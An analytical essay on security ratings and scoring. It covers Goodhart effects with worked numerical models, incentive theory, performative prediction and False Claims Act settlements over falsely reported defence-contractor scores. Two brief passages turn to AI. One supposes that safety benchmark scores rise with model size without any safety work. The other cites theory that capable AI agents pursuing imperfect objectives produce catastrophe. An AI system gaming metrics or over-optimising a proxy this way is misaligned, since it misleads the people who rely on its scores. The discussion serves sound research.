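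The overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor, behind patching speed and the measures for outdated desktop software, outdated mobile software and potentially unwanted programs. Marsh McLennan explains that these components had less weight in the rating than others that predicted less well. Bitsight planned to use the study to revise its formula, which is reasonable, but a rating tuned to these incidents would have to be tested on new ones.

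Both companies had something to gain from a positive result. Bitsight sells the ratings, and Marsh McLennan makes its money in an insurance market where, by its own account, insurers that use Bitsight data underwrite more than half of all premiums. Bitsight had no access to the incident data, which gives some protection against bias. Bitsight's own summary, *Marsh McLennan Study*, describes a comparison of 365,000 organisations, but that is the number of companies in the ratings data Bitsight supplied, about thirty times the number studied.

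The outcome was an insurance notice or claim, so the data omit incidents that clients handled quietly and companies without a policy. Marsh McLennan also reports no adjustment for size or industry. Size alone might produce part of the gradient, because a large company has more machines on the internet for Bitsight to find fault with and for attackers to try, and perhaps a department that files claims promptly. In a later Marsh McLennan analysis, announced through Business Wire, organisations that used automation to apply secure settings to their servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. This result is similarly ambiguous, because companies able to automate this are probably well run in other ways.

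Even so, the study supports a modest version of the claim about incidents, because insured companies with very low ratings had a clearly higher risk in the following year.

### What a fivefold difference in risk means

Suppose a company with a top score has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year and a company with a low score has a 5 per cent chance, about the ratio between Bitsight's highest and lowest bands. Suppose also that a market has 9,000 top scorers and 1,000 low scorers.

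| Group | Companies | Breached within the year | Unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorers | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Low scorers | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Ninety-five per cent of the low scorers go through the year without a breach. Top scorers account for 90 of the 140 breaches because there are so many of them. A buyer who refuses to deal with low scorers turns away 950 companies that would not have been breached, and the breach rate among its suppliers falls from 1.4 per cent to 1 per cent.

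How useful a score is depends on how many companies the decision covers. An insurer with 10,000 policies would expect 100 claims a year if all its clients had top scores and 500 if all had low scores, so it could lose money by charging both groups the same premium. If a buyer is choosing between two suppliers, one with a top score and one with a low score, there is a 94 per cent chance that neither will suffer a breach in the coming year, in which case the buyer can't tell whether the score helped.

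The more suppliers a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will be breached, even if all of them score well. A company with 200 suppliers, all top scorers, has an 87 per cent chance of at least one supplier breach within the year, if the risks are independent. It should expect about two breaches, compared with about ten if all 200 were low scorers. The scores are useful for choosing safer suppliers in this example, but a manager who took top scores to mean that no supplier would be breached will be wrong in most years.

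In the same figures, 99 per cent of top scorers and 95 per cent of low scorers went a year without an incident. A company's clean record for a year is therefore almost no evidence of which group it belongs to.

### What observation can and cannot refute

A longer record would help, but it could never prove that a system is secure. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, bases a general argument on this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He considers the set of all systems that will avoid a bad outcome, with no end date. One successful attack shows that a system is not in the set, but no observation can show that a system is in it, because an attack may still come later. For the same reason, no number of years without an attack can refute the claim that a system is insecure.

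Herley concludes that with security advice, "once we go wrong we stay wrong". A claim that a measure is necessary, meaning that any system without it is insecure, could be refuted only by a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can identify a secure system. A claim that a measure is sufficient can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that has it. New attacks can therefore always provide a reason to add a measure, but no possible event provides a reason to remove one.

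Passwords are the main example. Herley found no organisation that supported the usual advice (long, complex, unique, never written down, changed regularly) with evidence of better outcomes or a testable claim. Most people cannot fully follow the rule about unique passwords, because remembering a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

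The argument applies with some force to scores. Each check is in effect a piece of advice, and deducting points for failing it implies that projects without the practice are less secure. If an attacker breaks into a project with a perfect score, the publisher can add a check, but it is much harder to say what would persuade the publisher to drop one. Weights raise the same problem, because, as Herley points out, measures cannot be ranked systematically when their justifications cannot be tested. When researchers asked 231 security experts how important various pieces of advice were, the answers varied widely.

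The claim that a measure improves security can be as hard to refute as the claim that it is necessary. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) argued that we can say one system is more secure than another even if we can't call either secure. The paper itself addresses this argument. If a measure improves security, people who use it should fare better than people who don't. If the two groups fare the same, a defender of the measure can still say that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. The defender can also say that attackers may have found an easier way in for now, or that the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a benefit. Any of these explanations may be true, but if they are always available, no comparison of the two groups can refute the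 claim.

In Zahan's dissertation, projects with high scores for code review had more open vulnerabilities, slower repairs and slower updates than matched projects with low scores. Zahan suggests that review helps a community find more flaws, so a higher count may be a healthy sign. This is a weak explanation because the count covers flaws already listed in a public database, including those in other people's code, and a project does not add to that list by reviewing its own changes. Better detection also does not explain slower updates. If either a higher or a lower count would be taken as evidence that code review works, the count cannot test whether it does.

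Herley's remedy is to state in advance when the measure should make a visible difference, so that finding none would count against it. Security advice can fail such a test. Security specialists long assumed that requiring capitals, digits and symbols made passwords stronger, until researchers studied what people did under such rules. As Zahan recounts, they found that people often reused passwords or made small, predictable changes. This evidence could count against the rule because the claim was now about how people choose passwords, which researchers can study.

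A statement about security scores can be tested if it includes a number and a time limit. "Fewer than 2 per cent of companies rated above 750 will file a claim next year" can be proved true or false within twelve months, whereas "Companies rated above 750 are secure" cannot be confirmed. However, the testable statement applies only to the group, not to any particular company.

A mathematical proof can also establish that a design resists every attack of a certain kind, provided that its assumptions about the attacker hold. A successful attack of that kind would show that an assumption underestimated the attacker. Herley does not object to such proofs, which concern what is sufficient for security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) describes a broader proposal by the computer scientist Fred Schneider for general laws that would predict the consequences of design choices across technologies and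 attacks. Such laws would give a score's publisher a reason for its weights, but they do not seem close. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

### Whether different measures agree

Where outcomes are rare or hard to define, researchers can still check whether several measures of the same attribute agree. People who study language model benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks used to compare AI systems, have adopted this approach from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the current names for the two patterns that Cronbach and Meehl looked for in their anxiety example. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with measures of similar things, and discriminant validity means that it correlates less strongly with measures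 of different things.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses both in a latent factor model. In its simplest form, each test result is the sum of a hidden attribute, multiplied by a number called the loading, and an error specific to that test:

result = loading × attribute + error

When all variables are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If several tests that supposedly measure one attribute don't fit this pattern, they are probably measuring different things.

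The three outcomes in Zahan's dissertation do not all correlate positively, as they would if they reflected a single quality called security, with higher numbers always worse. Repair time and update time correlate at 0.7, as expected, since both measure how long a project leaves its dependencies unchanged. But the number of open vulnerabilities correlates at -0.3 with repair time and -0.4 with update time, so projects with more known vulnerabilities tended to update faster. Perhaps projects with many dependencies have both more places for a known flaw and more practice at updating. The negative correlations count against the dissertation's suggestion that update time could stand in for vulnerability counts where those are missing. They also mean that "better security outcomes" is not a single thing that a score could predict.

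AI safety benchmarks face the discriminant problem in particular. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can pick which of two described actions would cause harm. A model that knows more chemistry and law will get more answers right, even if it is just as willing to help someone do the harmful thing. If scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.8 with scores on a test of general knowledge and at only 0.3 with how often models refuse dangerous requests, it would be sensible to conclude that the benchmark measures knowledge. A developer could then report rising safety scores with each larger model without doing any work on safety.

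## Why a score stops tracking security once people aim at it

Any link between high scores and fewer incidents can weaken or vanish once buyers choose software by its score and maintainers work to raise it. Even if better data showed such a link, the finding would describe the scores as they were before many people relied on them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens, each with a simple model. Their examples come from outside security, but the models apply there too.

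### Choosing on noise

Every score contains some error. A tool may scan a project during an unusually active month, or a project may keep its files where the tool happens to read them generously. The score can be written as

S = V + E

where V is the project's true security and E is the error, both measured from their averages, so that each has a mean of zero. Suppose V and E are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. A score of 3 may then reflect good security, a lucky error or a mixture. Since V and E vary equally, on average each contributes half of the score, so the expected V at S = 3 is 1.5. For normal distributions in general,

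expected V = S × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

About 17 projects in 1,000 score 3 or more. Of those that score exactly 3, only about 17 in 1,000 have a true security of 3 or more. Errors cancel out over all projects, but the top scorers tend to be projects whose errors raised their scores, even when nobody has cheated. If the tool rescanned the projects that scored exactly 3 and made fresh errors, their average score would be 1.5. Errors caused by how a project arranges its files would recur, so detecting them would take a different tool.

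Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The effect is also fairly harmless, because the highest scorer is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, points out that Bayes' rule can correct for it, which matters most when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one supplier scores 3 on a self-assessment with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 on an outside audit with an error variance of 0.25. After the correction, their expected security is 1.5 and 2.0, so the buyer should prefer the lower scorer.

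A buyer also learns less from differences between top scorers. In this model, the correlation between score and security is 0.71 across all projects, but only about 0.31 among projects that score above 3. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions this correlation falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, while the expected value of the goal keeps growing. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A buyer who raises the cutoff still gets safer suppliers on average, but has little reason to pay extra for the highest score.

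Large errors in a score can be much more common than a normal distribution allows, and the top scores can then mislead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values of the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising the proxy goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common.

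Suppose a tool rates the security of 10,000 projects. Their true average is 5 out of 10, and 20 of them deserve a 10. The tool scores nearly all of them correctly, but it cannot parse the unusual layout of 50 average projects and gives each of them a 10. The 70 projects with a score of 10 then have an average security of only 6.4. The projects scored 9 deserve their 9, so a buyer who insists on a 10 gets less secure software on average than one who accepts a 9.

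How well a score selects secure projects also depends on which projects it overrates. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a proxy's large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Raising the cutoff on the proxy then pushes the expected goal towards its minimum, and in one version a cutoff ten times as high reduces it to a hundredth. Security scores may have errors of this kind, because a scanner often finds little to fault in a neglected project. Scorecard, for example, found no dangerous workflows in an empty repository.

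### Leaving the range the evidence came from

A real relation between a score and security may hold only over the observed range. Suppose companies take between 30 and 100 days to install software updates, and each day of delay adds 0.2 incidents a year per 1,000 companies, because attackers exploit flaws that the updates would have fixed. A researcher would find 20 incidents at 100 days and 6 at 30, and a straight line through these points would predict none at zero days.

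But attackers also sometimes take over a software project and publish an infected update. Suppose other users always detect these updates within a week, and that companies that install every update immediately suffer 10 incidents a year per 1,000 companies from this cause. Companies that wait a week avoid these incidents and suffer only the 1.4 caused by the delay. A score that awards points for every day saved will first push companies from 100 days down to 7, which is a great improvement, and then from 7 down to 0, which raises their incidents from 1.4 to 10.

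The straight line fails here because the researcher saw only part of the curve it simplifies. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which a different process takes over at the extreme. One required reviewer may catch many mistakes in a code change, but with ten, each may assume that the other nine have read it.

*Embedded Agency* compares this problem to extrapolation and noise to interpolation. A buyer can use data already collected to estimate how far to discount a noisy score, but the data from 30 to 100 days contain no sign of the turn at 7 days. The same concern applies to gates on Scorecard's total, since a company that demands a score of 7 is pushing maintainers well beyond the low scores that Zahan's 2025 study mostly compared.

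### Acting on a correlate that is not a cause

Imagine 2,000 open-source projects, half of them with a paid maintainer. Of the 1,000 with a maintainer, 900 have a security policy file, and 2 per cent of the 1,000 suffer an incident in a year. Of the 1,000 without a maintainer, 100 have the file, and 10 per cent of the 1,000 suffer an incident. The file has no effect on incidents in either group, but projects with it have an incident rate of 2.8 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for projects without it.

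A buyer can choose safer projects by picking only those with the file. A foundation that sees the same figures and writes the file for the other 1,000 projects does not reduce incidents, which stay at 120 a year. The buyer also can no longer use the file to tell projects apart, since every project now has one.

The foundation could instead pay a maintainer for every project. If paying maintainers is what reduces incidents, the number of incidents would fall from 120 to 40. The file would again stop predicting incidents, because projects with and without it would all have a rate of 2 per cent. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relation between proxy and goal, so they would class both of the foundation's choices as Goodhart effects. They also note that the outcome need not be worse. A score that no longer predicts incidents is therefore weak evidence that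 security has worsened.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on people who adapt to automated decisions. It distinguishes causal features, which change the true outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which do not. A score's publisher rarely knows which kind a check examines. Finding out would take an experiment in which some projects adopt the practice being checked and comparable ones do not.

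### Deliberate manipulation

So far nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Now suppose a registry contains 10,000 honest packages and 50 malicious ones, and a tenth of each group scores above 7. A company that admits only packages above 7 lets in 1,000 honest ones and 5 malicious ones. About half a per cent of the packages it admits are malicious, the same as in the whole registry, so the threshold neither lowers nor raises the chance that an admitted package is malicious.

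Then the attackers learn about the gate and raise all 50 of their packages above 7. The company now admits 50 malicious packages among 1,050, or 4.8 per cent. Choosing packages at random would be nearly ten times safer, because the gate rejects nine-tenths of the honest packages and none of the malicious ones. Attackers have more reason to raise their scores than most honest maintainers do, especially when the checks mostly look for documents that anyone can write.

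These attackers had their own aims before the score existed. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, cobra effects, for cases in which a reward creates the conflict. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras in response. A company that pays its developers for each vulnerability they fix gives them a similar incentive, since they can also put vulnerabilities into the code.

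This category overlaps with the other three because it is defined by who acts, while they are defined by what breaks. An attacker may, for example, exploit a scanner's errors or push a measure beyond the range where it worked. This category differs in practice because an opponent responds to corrections. A buyer can discount ordinary noise once, but a publisher that closes one loophole should expect attackers to look for the next.

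### Where ten hours go

Most people who work on a score are not attackers. They have limited time, and the score changes which work is rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying for a measured task encourages effort on it but draws attention away from the others. Their leading example was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

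Suppose a maintainer has ten hours to spend and wants the highest score. An hour of paperwork adds 3 points and no security. An hour spent restricting permissions to what people and programs need adds 1 point and 2 units of security.

| Hours on paperwork | Hours on permissions | Score | Security gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

All ten hours go to paperwork, because every hour moved to permissions lowers the score by 2 points. The score ranks the three choices in reverse order of security.

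The publisher can reverse the maintainer's choice by changing the weights. If it multiplies only the points for permissions by w, an hour on permissions earns w points, so the maintainer switches once w is above 3. The maintainer still spends all ten hours on paperwork when w is 2.9, but spends them all on permissions when w is 3.1, ending with 31 points and 20 units of security. The switch is abrupt because each task earns points at a constant rate.

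Capping the points paperwork can earn has a milder effect. With the original weights and a 12-point cap, the maintainer would spend four hours on paperwork and six on permissions, scoring 18 points and gaining 12 units of security. Most real checks have a maximum score, which limits this distortion as long as there are not too many paperwork checks.

Suppose the maintainer can also answer vulnerability reports, which no check covers, and that each hour of this adds 3 units of security but no points. A maintainer trying to maximize the score will spend no time on reports, whatever the weights. If the maintainer would have spent all ten hours on them without a score, security would have risen by 30 units, compared with 20 under the best weights.

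Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for a builder hired to renovate a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. If care is essential to the job's value, and time spent on one makes it harder to give time to the other, the best contract is a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This holds even if the builder does not mind the financial risk that bonuses bring, which is economists' usual objection to them.

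The proof assumes that, without a bonus, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner prefers. The same may well be true of a conscientious maintainer, but another maintainer might do no security work without a score, so 20 units would be a clear gain. Whether scoring helps therefore depends partly on what people would otherwise have done with the time, which is hard to learn from the scores.

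An hour of measured work may also displace less than an hour of unmeasured work. In a version of the model with one task of each kind, the net gain from rewarding the measured task is the value of the added work minus the value of the work it displaces. If an hour on permissions displaces half an hour on reports, the net gain is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 units. If it displaces more than 40 minutes, the net gain is negative, and the publisher would do better to give permissions no weight. If restricting permissions makes reports easier to handle, the case for rewarding it is stronger.

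Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to someone else, with weak rewards or none. For example, one member of a security team could manage configuration and be judged by the score, while a colleague answers vulnerability reports and gains nothing from a higher score.

### When better weights are enough

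Reweighting worked for permissions because people could not get the same points through paperwork. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a general condition for when reweighting works. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features, such as check results, which the actions raise at known rates. The evaluator can weight the features so that a person puts all their effort into one action if, and only if, no mixture of other actions would do at least as well on every feature with less total effort.

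In their example, a student has a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying is therefore the quickest way to raise either mark on its own. But matching an hour's study on both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 20 minutes longer than studying.

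A teacher can discourage cheating on the test and copying homework by balancing the weights of the two. With equal weights, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of cheating earns 3. If the test counts three times as much as the homework, study earns 8 and cheating earns 9, so the student cheats. With constant rates like these, study earns at least as many points as cheating or copying as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. But if cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, a student could do both and match an hour's study in 48 minutes, whatever weights the teacher chose.

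The same can happen with permissions. Suppose a tool judges them by reading the maintainer's description of who has access. If an hour spent writing that description adds 3 points to the check and an hour spent restricting access adds 1, the maintainer can get the same score from twenty minutes of writing as from an hour of restricting access. Raising the check's weight only increases the reward for writing. The publisher has to change the check itself, for example by having the tool test what each account can open.

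Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scoring rule in a broad class can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. Under the rules in this class, a better result on a check never lowers the score, and there is always at least one check on which a better result would raise it. A more sophisticated formula in this class therefore cannot make up for checks that are too easy to fake.

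The proof covers one person, or several people with the same abilities, who always want more points. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes later work in which people convert effort into results at different rates. In that setting, a nonlinear rule can succeed where weighted sums fail. This setting seems more realistic for security, since a company with a compliance department can produce documents much faster than a volunteer.

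Pass-or-fail rules also change the incentive, because someone who is sure to pass has no reason to do more work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to such rules and to people who do not fully understand the rule or what their work will change.

### A score that changes what it measures

Publishing a score can change the risk it is supposed to describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Its first example is a bank that thinks a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

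An example adapted from another, with figures added, shows how this might work for security ratings. Suppose a rating firm forecasts the chance of a breach over ten years for two equal-sized groups of suppliers, whose underlying chances are 70 and 30 per cent. Customers move from suppliers with bad forecasts to those with good ones, so the suppliers they leave have less to spend on security. For every point a forecast is above or below 50 per cent, the actual chance of a breach rises or falls by a fifth of a point from its underlying level.

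The firm publishes a forecast that 70 per cent of the weaker group will suffer a breach, and 74 per cent do. It corrects the forecast to 74 per cent, and the breach rate rises to 74.8. With repeated corrections, the forecasts settle at 75 per cent for the weaker group and 25 per cent for the stronger one, where they match the breach rates. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it is the best fit to the data that its own publication produces.

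A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. If the firm forecast breach rates of 83 and 17 per cent, the actual rates would be about 77 and 23 per cent. These forecasts are exaggerated, but their average squared error is lower than at the stable point because the outcomes have become more one-sided and so easier to predict. A rating firm judged only on accuracy could therefore gain from making weak suppliers weaker. A later overview, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), distinguishes predicting well by learning about the population from predicting well by steering it.

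A supplier's reaction can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose the supplier makes repairs whenever the firm forecasts a breach and relaxes its security whenever the firm forecasts safety. Each forecast then causes the opposite outcome, so a firm that refits its model to the latest data will keep alternating between the two forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles down if the population reacts weakly enough. They require the loss, the measure of prediction error that the firm minimises, to be strongly convex, meaning curved at least as sharply as a bowl of a certain steepness, and smooth enough that its slope never changes too abruptly. If γ is the minimum curvature, β the limit on how fast the slope changes and ε the strength of the population's reaction, the condition is

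ε < γ / β

When the condition holds, each refit reduces the distance to the stable point by at least a constant factor. In the supplier example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time. If any part of the condition fails, refitting may never converge.

Settling down improves a score's accuracy but doesn't necessarily make the projects it rates more secure. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants change details such as their number of credit lines without affecting whether they would default. A lender that refits its model to such applicants may learn to allow for these changes, but no applicant becomes more likely to repay. Similarly, a publisher that revises its weights after each round of gaming could recover some predictive power while every project stays as insecure as before.

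Accuracy and security can even move in opposite directions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that some predictions are meant to change the outcome, as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to prevent it. If a low score leads a maintainer to fix a serious flaw and no attack follows, the score was a poor prediction but improved security.

### When the cheapest way to pass is the real thing

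The main reply to Goodhart's law is that a target can improve the property it stands for, even among people who care only about the points, if doing the real work is the easiest way to earn them. Suppose a check tries to log in to a test account with the right password but no second proof of identity. If the account follows the same rules as everyone else's, the easiest way to pass may be to require a second proof from all users. If the check instead looked for a document promising that requirement, a team could pass by writing the document.

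Passing a check honestly does not always improve security. Installing updates on the day they appear would take real work, but in the earlier example it would raise the number of incidents. Work on a check can also displace work that the score doesn't measure. A demanding check might take a maintainer away from vulnerability reports for weeks, whereas requiring a second proof of identity takes little time once it is set up, so it is unlikely to displace much.

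Faking is often cheaper in the short run, but repeated scoring can change the comparison. In the model of Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, part of any real improvement carries over to the next round, while a faked result has to be faked again. They show that nobody will choose real improvement if

(1 − βγ) × cost of improving > cost of faking

where β is now the value a person puts on the next round relative to this one, and γ is the share of an improvement that survives until then. Suppose a point costs three hours to earn honestly and one hour to fake. If β is 0.95 and γ is 0.9, the long-run cost of honest work is 0.145 × 3, or about 26 minutes per point, so real improvement can pay. If only half of each improvement survives, the cost is about 95 minutes and faking always wins.

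Whether repeated security scoring favors honest work depends largely on whether faked results expire. A maintainer who pastes in a template policy keeps the points for years without further effort, so repeated scoring gives honest maintainers no advantage. An outside tester who asks for fresh evidence at each visit comes closer to the model's assumption that faked results expire. Such visits may also work better for checking restricted permissions than staff training, since people forget what they learned.

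The height of the pass mark also affects whether people fake. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level can make further improvement easier, as it would if a badge brought a project more volunteers. If the pass mark is too low, people rely on this help and fake whatever is still missing. If it is too high, keeping up the real standard takes more effort than the reward is worth, and those close enough to fake it do so. Between these extremes, honest effort can be the best strategy, and under certain conditions a series of rising pass marks can lead people to any chosen level without faking.

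Other recent theory concerns how hard people pursue a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies AI agents that pursue an imperfect description of what their designers want. Unless the description contains an enormous amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some description improves on the current situation, however little information is available. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

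The theorem does not cover security teams, but something similar may happen with them. A small bonus for a higher score might be enough to get a team to close the obvious gaps. If a contract worth millions depends on the same score, the team can afford to hire someone to search the rules for loopholes. The theorem can't be used to calculate how large the reward would have to be for a team to shift from closing gaps to looking for loopholes.

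*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that a proxy must be validated under the pressure it will face in use. Before adopting a gate, a company could test it by applying it to half of its teams, chosen at random, and showing the other half their scores without attaching consequences to them. After a year, testers who have not seen the scores would try to break into the systems of both halves. If the gated teams score much higher but their systems are broken into just as often as the other teams' systems, the gate has raised scores without improving security.

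## How scores have been gamed in practice

The easiest way to raise a score is to report a false one. US defence contractors could do this for years, because the Department of Defense let them assess themselves and enter the result in its database of suppliers. If the government catches them, it can sue under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable for damages. All six cases in the table ended in settlements. MORSECORP admitted the facts behind its case, but the claims against the other five remain allegations.

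| Contractor | Year settled | Payment | Score reported | Score found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | 104 | -142 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | 98 | None for the lab concerned |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | 110 | -170 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | No false score mentioned | |
| ILC Dover | 2026 | $13 million | No false score mentioned | |
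| Johnson Controls | 2026 | $5 million | No false score mentioned | |

### False numbers

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the Defense Department in January 2021 that it had scored 104 on a scale that runs from -203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was -142. The company did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company accepted responsibility for these facts when it settled.

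In its published admissions, MORSECORP does not say that anyone there knew in January 2021 that the 104 was wrong. If it was a mistake, it was a very large one. A contractor that failed all 42 five-point requirements and met every other requirement would still score -100. MORSECORP also admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for its systems until January 2021. A contractor without a plan gets no score, so the company claimed a nearly perfect score at about the earliest time it could have had one.

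The eleven months are harder to explain as a mistake. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE*, a law firm's commentary on the case, no express rule requires a contractor to revise its score when an outside assessment produces a lower one. A company that pays for an honest assessment can therefore have a good score in the government's database and a bad one in its own files.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored its systems at -170 in February 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The later score doesn't establish what the earlier one should have been, because more than two years separate them. But a score of 110 requires a contractor to meet every requirement, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees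 to Pay $507,144* alleges that some important safeguards were missing from May 2021 onwards. If so, the 110 was false when LOGZONE reported it.

### A score for some other system

A contractor can also report a score for a system that has little to do with the contract. In *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), the Justice Department accused the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) of doing this. Georgia Tech and the corporation that signs its research contracts had reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020, but the department alleged that the university had no campus-wide system. Former employees called the scored environment "fictitious" and said the score was "not actually describing something that exists".

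Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab worked on cyber-defence for the Air Force and for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The government alleged that nobody had ever calculated a score for the lab, that it had no security plan until at least February 2020, and that it failed to install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021, a year after the university reported a campus-wide score of 98. A former manager at the Georgia Tech Research Corporation had warned that officials would mistake the campus-wide figure for an overall score. The former manager said the university submitted it anyway because "They wanted the money". Posting a score was a condition of getting the contracts. The case ended in 2025 with a payment of $875,000 and no determination of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

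Choosing what to score is a normal part of any assessment and need not be dishonest. A company might keep all its sensitive defence data on twenty well-protected machines and score only those, which is sensible as long as the data stay there. If engineers copy the files to their ordinary laptops, the score becomes misleading even though the twenty machines have not changed. A buyer therefore needs to know which machines a score covers and where the contract's data are. Better checks would not have helped in the Georgia Tech case, since every mark behind the score of 98 could have been correct for the environment it described.

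### Missing safeguards without a false score

The other three settlements of 2026 appear to concern missing safeguards rather than scores. The government alleged that a Honeywell business unit billed it between April 2020 and December 2023 while one of the unit's networks lacked required safeguards. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) contains no allegation about a score. According to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026), the alleged failures at ILC Dover, an aerospace manufacturer, were missing safeguards and security plans. Its parent company said that it had resolved the issues before settling and did not admit liability. AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026) describes a similar failure to protect government information under contracts with NASA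 and three federal departments.

According to these accounts, the three companies took money without providing the security they had promised, which may be fraud but doesn't involve gaming a score. These cases make up about $20 million of the $26 million in the table, so the total for cybersecurity settlements would greatly exaggerate how much false scoring the government has caught.

### Having someone else do the scoring

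The Department of Defense set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2019, largely to counter false self-scoring with outside assessments, and began to apply it in November 2025. The first phase relies mostly on self-assessment. The second would have required independent assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026.

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research had suggested that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work. One estimate put the cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. The first phase remains in force, according to Alspach's *CMMC* (2026), and contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements.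 The second phase did not start in November as planned, and in December 2026 a contractor's own assessment can still be enough to win a contract.

Contractors can get an outside assessment voluntarily, and many do. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate that the second phase would have required or were working towards it. The survey came from Redspin, a company that carries out such assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than most contractors. A voluntary scheme also leaves out the companies that most need checking, since a contractor that has reported 110 but would score -170 has a strong reason not to invite an assessor. Even honest contractors may be overconfident. Kovacs (2026), *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*,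 covers two industry surveys from August 2026 that found contractors growing more confident in their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged.

### What a false score would have to cost

Without routine outside assessment, the department has to rely on deterrence. A contractor that cares only about money will report honestly if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

Here G is what the contractor gains from the false score, including the money it saves on security. F is the total it pays if the government catches it, and p is the chance that it is caught.

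The LOGZONE case gives a rough idea of F. The company received $682,193 under its contracts and paid $507,144 to settle. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) points out that this was exactly twice the $253,572 counted as restitution, whereas a company that loses at trial typically pays three times the damages. If restitution is a fair measure of the gain, settling for double deters only contractors who think their chance of getting caught is more than one in two. Triple damages would lower that threshold to one in three.

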